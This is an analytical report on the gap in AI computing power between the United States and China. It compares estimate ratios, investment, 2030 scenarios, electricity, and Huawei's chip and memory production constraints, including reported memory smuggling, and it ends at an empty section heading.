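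The estimate of DeepSeek's computing power more than doubles when its chips are compared by memory bandwidth instead of processing speed. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to about 20,000 H100s and similar H800s, and 30,000 H20s. Together, these are equivalent to about 10,000 B300s by speed but 23,000 by bandwidth. The H20s account for less than a fifth of the total by speed and almost two-thirds by bandwidth.

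Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew by a factor of only 2.6. A comparison based only on 8-bit speed can therefore miss much of what determines how many users a company can serve.

### Ten to one at the end of 2026

Pilz and Khan project that at the end of 2026 the top five American developers will average 1.37 million B300 equivalents each, and the top five Chinese developers 130,000. The ratio is about ten to one, with an 80% interval from 6 to 18. The gap is large even at the low end, but the interval is wide enough that a change of one or two in the ratio between estimates means little.

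Their other ratios show how much depends on what they count.

- By where the chips are, the United States has 11 times as much compute as China.
- By who uses them, the ratio is 8.1 to one.
- For the top five developers by memory bandwidth, it is 6.2 to one.

The first two ratios differ mainly because Chinese companies use chips abroad. If American users have about as much compute as there is in the United States, the ratios imply that Chinese users have 36% more than there is in China, so roughly a quarter of their compute would be in other countries. This inference is rough because American companies also use chips abroad and foreign companies use chips in the United States.

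The US-to-China ratio is higher for the top five developers than for all users, which suggests that a few companies hold a larger share of compute in the United States than in China. This concentration is an advantage at the frontier, because a lab can't train a model on chips that belong to many other companies.

The bandwidth ratio is lower because of chips like the H20. This ratio implies that the leading Chinese developers have about 1.7 times as much bandwidth per unit of computing speed as the leading American ones. Their disadvantage is therefore smaller in answering users' questions and in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

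### How other estimates compare

Epoch AI's newest figures count chips by the country where they end up. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their total computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

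Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower figure. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate for smuggling would raise the share to about 8%. That would still exclude chips the companies rent, because the explorer counts chips by owner.

Three other estimates are similar. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang, gives a ratio of roughly seven to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) uses nine to one.

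| Source | What it compares | US compute as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan | Chips in each country, end of 2026 | 11 |
| Pilz and Khan | Top five developers, end of 2026 | 10 |
| Parrack | AI compute, October 2026 | 9 |
| Pilz and Khan | Chips by user, end of 2026 | 8.1 |
| Epoch AI | Chips delivered since 2022 | about 7 |
| Freedom Frequency | Compute capacity, November 2026 | about 7 |
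| Pilz and Khan | Top five developers by bandwidth, end of 2026 | 6.2 |
| AI Futures Project | Advanced chips, 2024 | 5 |

These eight estimates aren't independent, because several analysts rely on the same sales data and the same guesses about smuggling. If Huawei made far more chips than SemiAnalysis thinks, or smugglers moved far more than Epoch AI's median estimate, most of the ratios would be too high.

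The gap looks much smaller in electrical capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2026 and that China has over 24, a ratio of about 2.3 to one. But these data centres also run software for shops, banks and video services, and a gigawatt of older or less efficient chips does less AI work than a gigawatt of B300s. The Chinese figure comes from a survey of more than 1,000 sites, and earlier published estimates differed by a factor of 15.

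### How could China come out ahead?

The official Chinese institute put China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 39% and the United States' share at 31%. Figures like these can come from a real count that gives weak chips too much weight, so they weren't necessarily made up.

Computing power can be measured by speed with 32-bit numbers, which scientific computing often needs but modern AI mostly doesn't. A B300 does about 80 trillion such calculations a second and an H20 does 44 trillion, so by this measure an H20 is worth more than half a B300, compared with 6% by 8-bit speed. If one country has 100 B300s and another has 200 H20s, the second has 11% of their combined computing power by 8-bit speed but 52% by 32-bit speed.

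Estimates also depend on what counts as an AI chip. Epoch AI's sales data cover the flagship products of five designers. A broader count might include graphics cards, older processors, chips from smaller Chinese companies, and chips in government-funded computing centres that no frontier lab uses. China probably has a lot of this hardware. Counting every chip equally raises China's share in Epoch AI's data only from 10% to 18%, so a broader definition or a different number format would have to explain most of the remaining difference.

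The 39% figure may therefore measure something accurately, but it is very weak evidence of who can train a frontier model. Even with perfect connections between the chips, 200 H20s would take more than eight times as long as 100 B300s to do the same 8-bit calculations.

### Money for AI companies and data centres

Investment is an early sign of future computing power, though the most quoted figures are misleading. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China.

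That comparison mostly covers private investment in AI companies. It leaves out Chinese state funds, which support many start-ups and chip companies, and what large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance spend from their own profits. It also omits Google's and Meta's own spending, but private funding is a particularly poor guide to China. The $2 billion that Moonshot was seeking in June 2026 would equal 16% of the Chinese total.

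Capital spending is a better measure because much of it goes on chips and data centres. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) reports that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba had promised more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

ByteDance is spending much more. By early May it had raised its 2026 budget by at least 25%, partly because memory had become more expensive, and was giving a larger share to Chinese chips (Feng, 2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the company was considering spending up to $70 billion, compared with about $25 billion in 2025. AESOP Academy (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's report, adds that ByteDance could pay for most of this from its 2025 profit of about $50 billion. It also places ByteDance in the same tier as Meta and Microsoft, which seems too generous, since the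 four American companies would spend an average of more than $160 billion each.

If ByteDance spends the full $70 billion, it and Alibaba would together spend about $88 billion in 2026, and the four American companies would spend a little over seven times as much. Adding Tencent and other Chinese companies would lower the ratio, while adding Oracle and the companies that build for OpenAI would raise it.

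A dollar also buys less compute in China. AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If all the money went on compute at those prices, a seven-to-one ratio in spending would mean a ratio of about 12 to one in compute. Rented chips complicate the comparison further, because the spending on them appears in their owners' accounts.

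### Three to 17 times as much by 2030

The ratio could change quickly because most AI chips are new. If the world's compute grows 2.6 times in a year, chips delivered during that year make up about 60% of the total at the end. An export decision can therefore have a large effect within a year or two.

The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise. If the US government allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's latest design that the company proposed for China, the United States would gain less than four times as much. The government has licensed some sales of the H200, an older chip, but has not approved the B30A or a complete ban.

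Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, extends the comparison to 2030. It divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. It covers two scenarios for American policy, each with a slow and a fast expansion of Chinese chip production.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
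|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on chips and renting | 17 times | 5 times |

In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips only through the large American cloud companies. The US lead in computing power peaks at seven times in 2027, then shrinks as Chinese companies rent more. The American government would know who was using the chips and could, at least in principle, cut off their access.

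In the second scenario, the US government stops most smuggling and unapproved renting, and withdraws the licences for H200s. The lead in 2027 is 12 times instead of six. After that, the lead depends mainly on how fast Chinese factories expand. By 2030 it reaches 17 times if they expand slowly, or falls to five times if they expand quickly.

Strict controls therefore raise the ratio of American to Chinese computing power by a factor of 3.4 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only by about 1.7 if it grows quickly. Advocates of controls can point to the first result. Opponents argue that controls push China to build its own industry faster, which would make the second result more likely. Rhodium's scenarios can't show whether that is true, because they treat policy and production as independent.

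Current production fits the slow case better. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. But other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and four years is long enough for a manufacturing breakthrough.

Policy is harder to predict. A US rule from November 2026 restricting renting by Chinese companies points towards the second scenario, but Rhodium Group thinks a mixture of the two is most likely. That would put the multiple between the extremes, perhaps close to where it is now.

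### Electricity

China's advantage in electricity comes from how quickly it adds generating capacity. Its National Energy Administration reported more than 400 gigawatts of new capacity in 2024, while the US Energy Information Administration reported about 49 for the United States. Solar panels, which produce power for only part of the day, made up well over half of the Chinese total, so the difference in usable electricity is smaller than the eight-to-one difference in new capacity, though still very large.

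China also has about 20 gigawatts of data centres under way, and companies have announced another 30, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026), which cites SemiAnalysis. Finishing them all would triple China's present capacity. ByteDance uses about a fifth of the present capacity, or roughly five gigawatts, and leases most of it.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that permits and regulation could keep US electricity supply from meeting the demand of large AI data centres. *The Weakest Link*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the US leads in data centre power for now, but that China may be better placed later because of its larger energy base and central planning.

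At present, though, electricity doesn't seem to be limiting Chinese labs. A B300 needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The top five Chinese developers will have about 650,000 B300 equivalents between them at the end of 2026. Even if their chips used three times as much electricity for the same work, they would need only about four gigawatts, a sixth of China's data centre capacity. The top five American developers would need about 14 gigawatts, a quarter of US capacity.

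More electricity can partly make up for worse chips. Huawei's large systems use more than twice as much power as Nvidia's for each calculation, which is a serious problem in Virginia but a manageable one in Inner Mongolia. Electricity can't replace chips that China doesn't have, though, so China's power supply would matter most if its chip production grew quickly while American data centres were still waiting for grid connections. Rhodium's multiples of three and five for the American lead in that case could then be too high, because American chips without electricity don't add to that lead.

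## Why can China not yet make enough advanced AI chips?

China is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and its factories can't make processors with features as small as TSMC's. Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The average Nvidia chip is also nearly seven times as powerful as the average Ascend, so Huawei's total output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

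### Printing fine patterns without EUV

Chip factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a coated wafer, repeating this for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths allow finer lines. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while SMIC's older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres.

SMIC can still make lines finer than its machines can print in one pass. It uses multi-patterning, which splits a layer's pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them one after another, placing the new lines between the earlier ones. This takes more machine time, etching and cleaning, and every pass must line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres.

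As an invented example, suppose a chip has 20 fine layers and each pass spoils 1% of the chips. With one pass per layer, 82% of the chips work at the end. With four passes per layer, only 45% work, and each wafer costs more because the factory uses four times as much machine time on those layers. Chan told the House committee that multi-patterning severely reduces Chinese yields and raises the cost of each chip.

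Chinese processors also have a lower transistor density. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to remain about twice as dense through 2030, because both companies are improving.

The yield problem is worse for large chips. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip) is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips worked, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect rate.

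This probably explains why Huawei's new chips use smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. Huawei would therefore get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but each chip would be less powerful. SMIC's real yields are secret and may be better.

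*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, also notes the step backwards and suggests that most or even all of the earlier Ascends contained dies that TSMC had made illicitly. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million such dies. A design that worked on TSMC's production lines may have been too large to make economically on SMIC's.

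Production in China is also slow. JP Morgan analysts estimate that processing a wafer takes about six months, and packaging and assembling the chips takes another two, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. New factory capacity would therefore take about eight months to produce finished chips.

### China's own lithography machines

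A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, according to a Reuters report that Chan cites, but commercial use is probably years away. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to make a difference until after 2030. A prototype only has to show that the light source and optics work, while a production machine has to print wafers around the clock with almost no errors. ASML needed more than ten years to get from its first demonstration machines to mass production. Chinese engineers may need less time because, unlike ASML's engineers, they already know that the method works.

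China is also trying to replace the DUV machines it imports. SMIC has begun testing the country's first immersion DUV machine, made by Shanghai Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei and the toolmaker SiCarrier. Immersion machines print through a thin film of water to get finer lines. A working machine would protect SMIC from tighter controls on DUV sales, but SMIC would still need multi-patterning.

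In 2025 SMIC could still import some suitable machines. Patel and colleagues pointed out that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can make 7-nanometre-class chips, was allowed into China, including some SMIC factories. SMIC's main problem is therefore the cost and quality of the chips it can make, more than a complete lack of equipment.

### Memory and the December 2024 controls

A high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack consists of thin memory dies piled vertically, with wires running up through them. Thousands of tiny wires connect the stack to the processor, so the processor can read its memory much faster than it could through an ordinary circuit board. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* lists three things a maker must master: the memory dies, the base die that routes signals in and out, and the packaging that binds them together.

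On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on HBM sales to China and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues. Together with earlier shipments and stacks from other suppliers, this gave Chinese companies about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

The stockpile matters because a shortage of memory can limit processor output even when there are enough good dies. For example, a factory that processes 10,000 wafers with 70 dies each, at a yield of 40%, would get 280,000 good dies, enough for 140,000 processors with two dies each. If each processor also needs eight memory stacks and only 800,000 stacks are available, the factory can make only 100,000 processors, leaving 80,000 good dies unused until more memory arrives.

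Raising the yield to 50% would give the factory another 70,000 good dies but no more processors, because memory is the limit. Another 80,000 memory stacks would allow it to make 10,000 more processors. Some processors also fail during assembly. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages worked in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the factory would sell only 80,000 processors and waste 160,000 scarce memory stacks.

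Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could have supplied Huawei with enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million of the older 910Bs, but Huawei didn't have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finish them all. With unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026.

Chan disagrees and names factory capacity as China's main bottleneck, but Huawei's behaviour fits a memory shortage better. Half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 are a version called the 950PR, which probably uses something close to the slower memory found in phones instead of HBM. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR. It sells the 950PR mainly for processing users' questions and documents, which depends less on memory speed than writing answers does.

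According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials in trade talks asked the United States to relax its export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This may indicate that HBM is the more pressing shortage, though the negotiators may simply have asked for what they thought they could get.

### Smuggled memory at $4,000 a unit

The Information, which interviewed smugglers and Huawei customers, reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix (cited in Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they follow the export rules.

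The report describes one method of smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM). US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a package containing both memory and a processor can be exported depends on the processor's speed. One smuggler therefore designs processors too weak to be useful in a data centre. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach good HBM to them, and couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China. Workshops there heat the packages, lift off the memory and throw away the processors. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp during removal.

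A Shenzhen broker said that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes that the whole chip sells for around $20,000. Smuggling at these prices can fill some urgent orders, but it's a very expensive way to supply mass production. The account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so the scale of the smuggling is unknown.

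### CXMT's slow start in HBM

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already mass-produces modern memory for computers and phones. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was only a couple of years behind the leaders in ordinary memory. They expected it to make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Progress seems to have been slower. CXMT had planned to launch HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, in the first half of 2026, but Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that it hadn't yet placed any orders for mass production. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier.

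These reports make part of Epoch AI's production estimate doubtful. The estimate includes 320,000 950DTs for 2026, three-quarters of them with Chinese HBM. But *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, cites a research forecast that the 950DT will not be supplied in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027. If Huawei finished none of them in 2026, its output would drop to 1.18 million chips, with about 3% of Nvidia's computing power.

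CXMT plans to expand quickly. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the company will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished Ascend chip, so most of the capacity that CXMT adds in late 2026 will not contribute to finished Ascend chips until 2027.

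### Packaging is easier for China

Packaging is one of China's strengths. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. US export controls also don't cover most of the tools for thinning wafers, aligning them and bonding dies.

SMIC can't give Huawei much more speed through finer printing. Huawei wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's new process will probably fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Unless the design improves a lot, each 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon, so Huawei would have to use larger dies, put more dies in each package, or both. Larger dies have lower yields, and a package with more parts has more ways to fail and wastes more memory and good dies when it does.

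Packaging HBM is also difficult because stacking memory dies requires very precise bonding. This stage could limit supply even after CXMT makes suitable dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. Wccftech reports that JCET has shown a package design for HBM3E but lacks the capacity to manufacture it.

### Chipmaking tools and spare parts

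China still depends on foreign machines for many steps besides lithography. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research lead in machines for depositing and etching thin films, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with both. Chinese companies, including Naura and AMEC, sell their own versions with government support.

Chinese chipmakers have bought far more equipment than they immediately needed. Export controls usually become public before they take effect, and Japan and the Netherlands often follow American rules six months late or not at all. Patel and colleagues describe how Chinese companies use these gaps to order years' worth of tools. CXMT did so in 2024, when it expected a US blacklisting that never came. Huawei bought almost no equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and became the world's fourth-largest buyer.

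Uneven export controls also leave China a way to buy some of the equipment for making HBM. To connect the layers of an HBM stack, a factory etches deep holes through the silicon and fills them with metal. According to Epoch AI, the controls cover machines for filling the holes and Lam's machines for etching them, but not Tokyo Electron's etching machines.

A stock of machines needs replacement parts, because valves, pumps, lenses and chambers wear out. Chinese companies have prepared for this too. By 2021, more than 800 staff at the memory maker YMTC had spent two years working full-time on removing American suppliers, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. They worked out which foreign companies supplied the American toolmakers and tried to buy parts directly from those companies. More recently, SemiAnalysis said that controls on parts wouldn't stop shipments of vacuum chamber components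 from countries such as Switzerland, which has no matching rules. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, proposes closing gaps in the rules on DUV machines and their maintenance. Stricter limits on servicing could reduce the output of factories that China has already built, whereas limits on new sales only slow expansion.

### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

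The table uses Epoch AI's figures for speed, bandwidth and links. Nvidia's memory sizes come from its own specifications.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main year of launch | 2025 | Late 2026 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
| 4-bit speed (trillion calculations a second) | Not supported | 2,000 | 13,500 | 35,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 144 | 288 | 288 |
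| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.2 | 4 | 8 | 22 |
| Link to other chips (terabytes a second, each way) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit calculations but has only twice the memory bandwidth. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT is therefore much more competitive for generating answers for users than for pretraining.

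In 8-bit calculations, the 950DT is only about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, however, ranks the 950PR, which has the same processor, between the H100 and the newer H200. That ranking probably compares the Huawei chip's 4-bit speed with Nvidia's 8-bit speed, which are almost equal. The comparison is fair for a model that runs well with 4-bit numbers, but not for most training.

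Huawei is catching up in the speed of the links between chips, where its 950DT matches the rated speed of Nvidia's B300. But Nvidia guarantees that speed between any two of the 72 chips in a rack. Huawei's figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into a much larger shared network, so two distant chips in that network may communicate far more slowly.

Software is a greater weakness. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips, has benefited from years of work with leading AI labs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. Huawei has published much of the code for its alternative, CANN, and its 950 chip can run programs written in a style closer to Nvidia's. This should make switching from Nvidia easier.

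### Larger clusters and their power bill

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, filling 16 racks with Ascend 910Cs. It is about 1.7 times as fast in 16-bit calculations as a single rack of 72 B300s, but uses more than five times as many chips.

A CloudMatrix needs well over three times the power of the Nvidia rack, partly because it uses more than twice as much electricity for each calculation. If each B300 uses about two kilowatts, the Nvidia rack would use roughly 144 kilowatts and the CloudMatrix at least 475. To offset this cost, China has offered energy subsidies of up to 50% to companies that buy domestic chips, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. A 50% subsidy would cancel most of the difference in the electricity bill for the same work, but the buyer would still need more chips, cables and floor space.

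The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects 8,192 chips. According to IEEE ComSoc, Huawei's Eric Xu said such systems were the most powerful in the world and would remain so "for years to come". IEEE ComSoc names power consumption as their shortcoming. At 4-bit precision, one SuperPoD is about as fast as 1,200 Nvidia B300 chips, or 17 Nvidia racks.

At this size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It arranges 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD, and messages between groups have to share connections. This suits mixture-of-experts models fairly well, because operators can spread a model's experts over many chips, so each chip stores less, and the messages between experts are small. It is much less suitable for work that constantly moves large amounts of data between distant chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements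 that would show how much this slows such work.

Clusters also don't solve the shortage, because they need the same scarce chips. If Huawei did make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, they would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. McGuire estimated that even with very high production, Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its smaller racks.

### Training models on Chinese chips

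According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also blame Huawei's chips for delaying DeepSeek's next model.

Training a model is harder on chips and their software than using it to answer questions, because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 will have five or six failures a day, and each one can interrupt the training run. McGuire describes Huawei's Ascend chips as much less reliable than Nvidia's.

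Weak software also leaves much of a chip's speed unused. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. Comparisons based on specifications, including the 4% figure, therefore probably overstate Huawei's performance by a quarter or more.

Still, large training runs on Ascend are possible. In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed. Huawei's engineers know the chips better than any customer, so DeepSeek or Moonshot might not be able to do the same without a lot of help.

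Newer chips may change that. 中财网 reports that several model developers found the 950DT suitable for training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters, several times the size of Kimi K3. The claim comes from investment research and describes tests, so a finished frontier model would be much better evidence. DeepSeek is also helping Huawei design future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. Nvidia improved its software by working this way with demanding customers, and a shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese labs a strong reason to put in the effort.

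### How many chips does Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and those for 2026 by even more.

| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with only Chinese HBM |
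| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Bloomberg, cited by IEEE ComSoc | | 600,000, counting only the 910C |

Some of the 2026 estimates measure different things. Patel and colleagues' low figure covers what Huawei could produce without foreign memory, while Epoch AI counts every source it could identify.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
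| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips rely on foreign HBM, and that third provides more than 40% of the total computing power. The 910C lacks native support for 8-bit calculations, so Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed, and on that basis each 910C counts for more than a 950. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then have to replace 430,000 chips a year before its output can grow.

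The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted memory to China, and it calls the result highly speculative.

The Institute for Progress gives a much lower estimate. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites its range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents for Huawei in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI's total converts to about 350,000, or about 200,000 without the chips that use foreign HBM, so much of the disagreement may be over how much foreign memory Huawei still has.

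### Where the 4% and 2% come from

Anthropic's policy paper claimed in May 2026 that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper cites an analysis of the two companies' product plans, and its numbers match those McGuire published in December 2025.

McGuire multiplied each chip's rated performance by the number its maker would produce. The 4% and 2% come from the high case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, while Nvidia makes 6.75 million and then about 10 million. Huawei's share halves even though its production doubles, because Nvidia sells more chips and each new generation of its chips is much faster.

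Anthropic doesn't mention that these figures assume very high Chinese production. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, which would bring its share to about 2% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic chose the higher figures even though it competes with Chinese labs and wants stricter export controls, which could have biased it towards lower ones. Epoch AI assumes fewer Ascends than McGuire's high case but gets a similar share for 2026, just under 4%, partly because it also expects fewer Nvidia chips.

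McGuire's 2027 figure may already be too low. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year, because the 960 was due in the last quarter. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT will now arrive in the first quarter, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, which is more bandwidth than a B300 has. It should be twice as fast as the 950. If half of Huawei's chips in 2027 were 960DTs, its total computing power would be 50% higher, and its share in the high case would rise from 2% to 3%.

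### Could Chinese output grow faster than expected?

Some forecasts have already proved too low. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. Huawei nevertheless designed the 950PR around slower memory, and that chip alone may account for 750,000 units.

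Manufacturing capacity is also growing quickly. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced production to rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and cited reports that new factories linked to Huawei could together exceed SMIC's output. Chan's testimony cites a plan by SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei's partners to increase advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers within one or two years. It gives these as yearly totals, but monthly totals would fit SemiAnalysis's numbers much better. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argues that doubling SMIC's capacity, making dies smaller and using advanced packaging could together give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

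Chinese companies made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei accounted for only about half of that, Chan reports. Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, though JP Morgan expected it to get only 300,000 to 350,000 from SMIC. Counting companies other than Huawei doesn't help China much in a comparison with the United States, which has suppliers besides Nvidia. McGuire calculated that 300,000 Cambricon chips would add 12% to Huawei's total for 2025 in the high case, while Google's chips would add 34% to Nvidia's.

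All of this makes a large rise in Chinese production likely, but to match Nvidia in 2026, Huawei would have to make 26 times as much computing power as Epoch AI expects. Even if Huawei made twice as much as expected, its output would be less than 8% of Nvidia's.

More memory will also help less over time. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is almost 200 times as large. By 2028, CXMT's expansion could shrink Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times. But Nvidia's faster processors would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. The main limit on Huawei's output would then be the processors that SMIC can make.

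Huawei hopes to get around that limit by stacking two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The company is starting with phone chips and plans to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030. Both layers have to work, which is manageable for small dies but very hard for large ones. If 70% of phone-sized dies are good, about half of the two-layer stacks will work. With the same density of defects, little more than 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would work. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, made on a much finer process.

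In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China has 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year. That would be at most 18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

For Chinese labs, though, the absolute amount matters as well as the share. Huawei's 2026 output equals more than half of the computing power that the five largest Chinese developers will have at the end of the year. Those developers won't receive all of it, and the 950PR is a poor substitute for a B300 in training. But if Huawei reached even the low end of the 2030 case, it would make about 14 times as much computing power each year as it does now, enough for much larger training runs than any Chinese lab can attempt today.

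## How have US export controls changed China's access to American chips?

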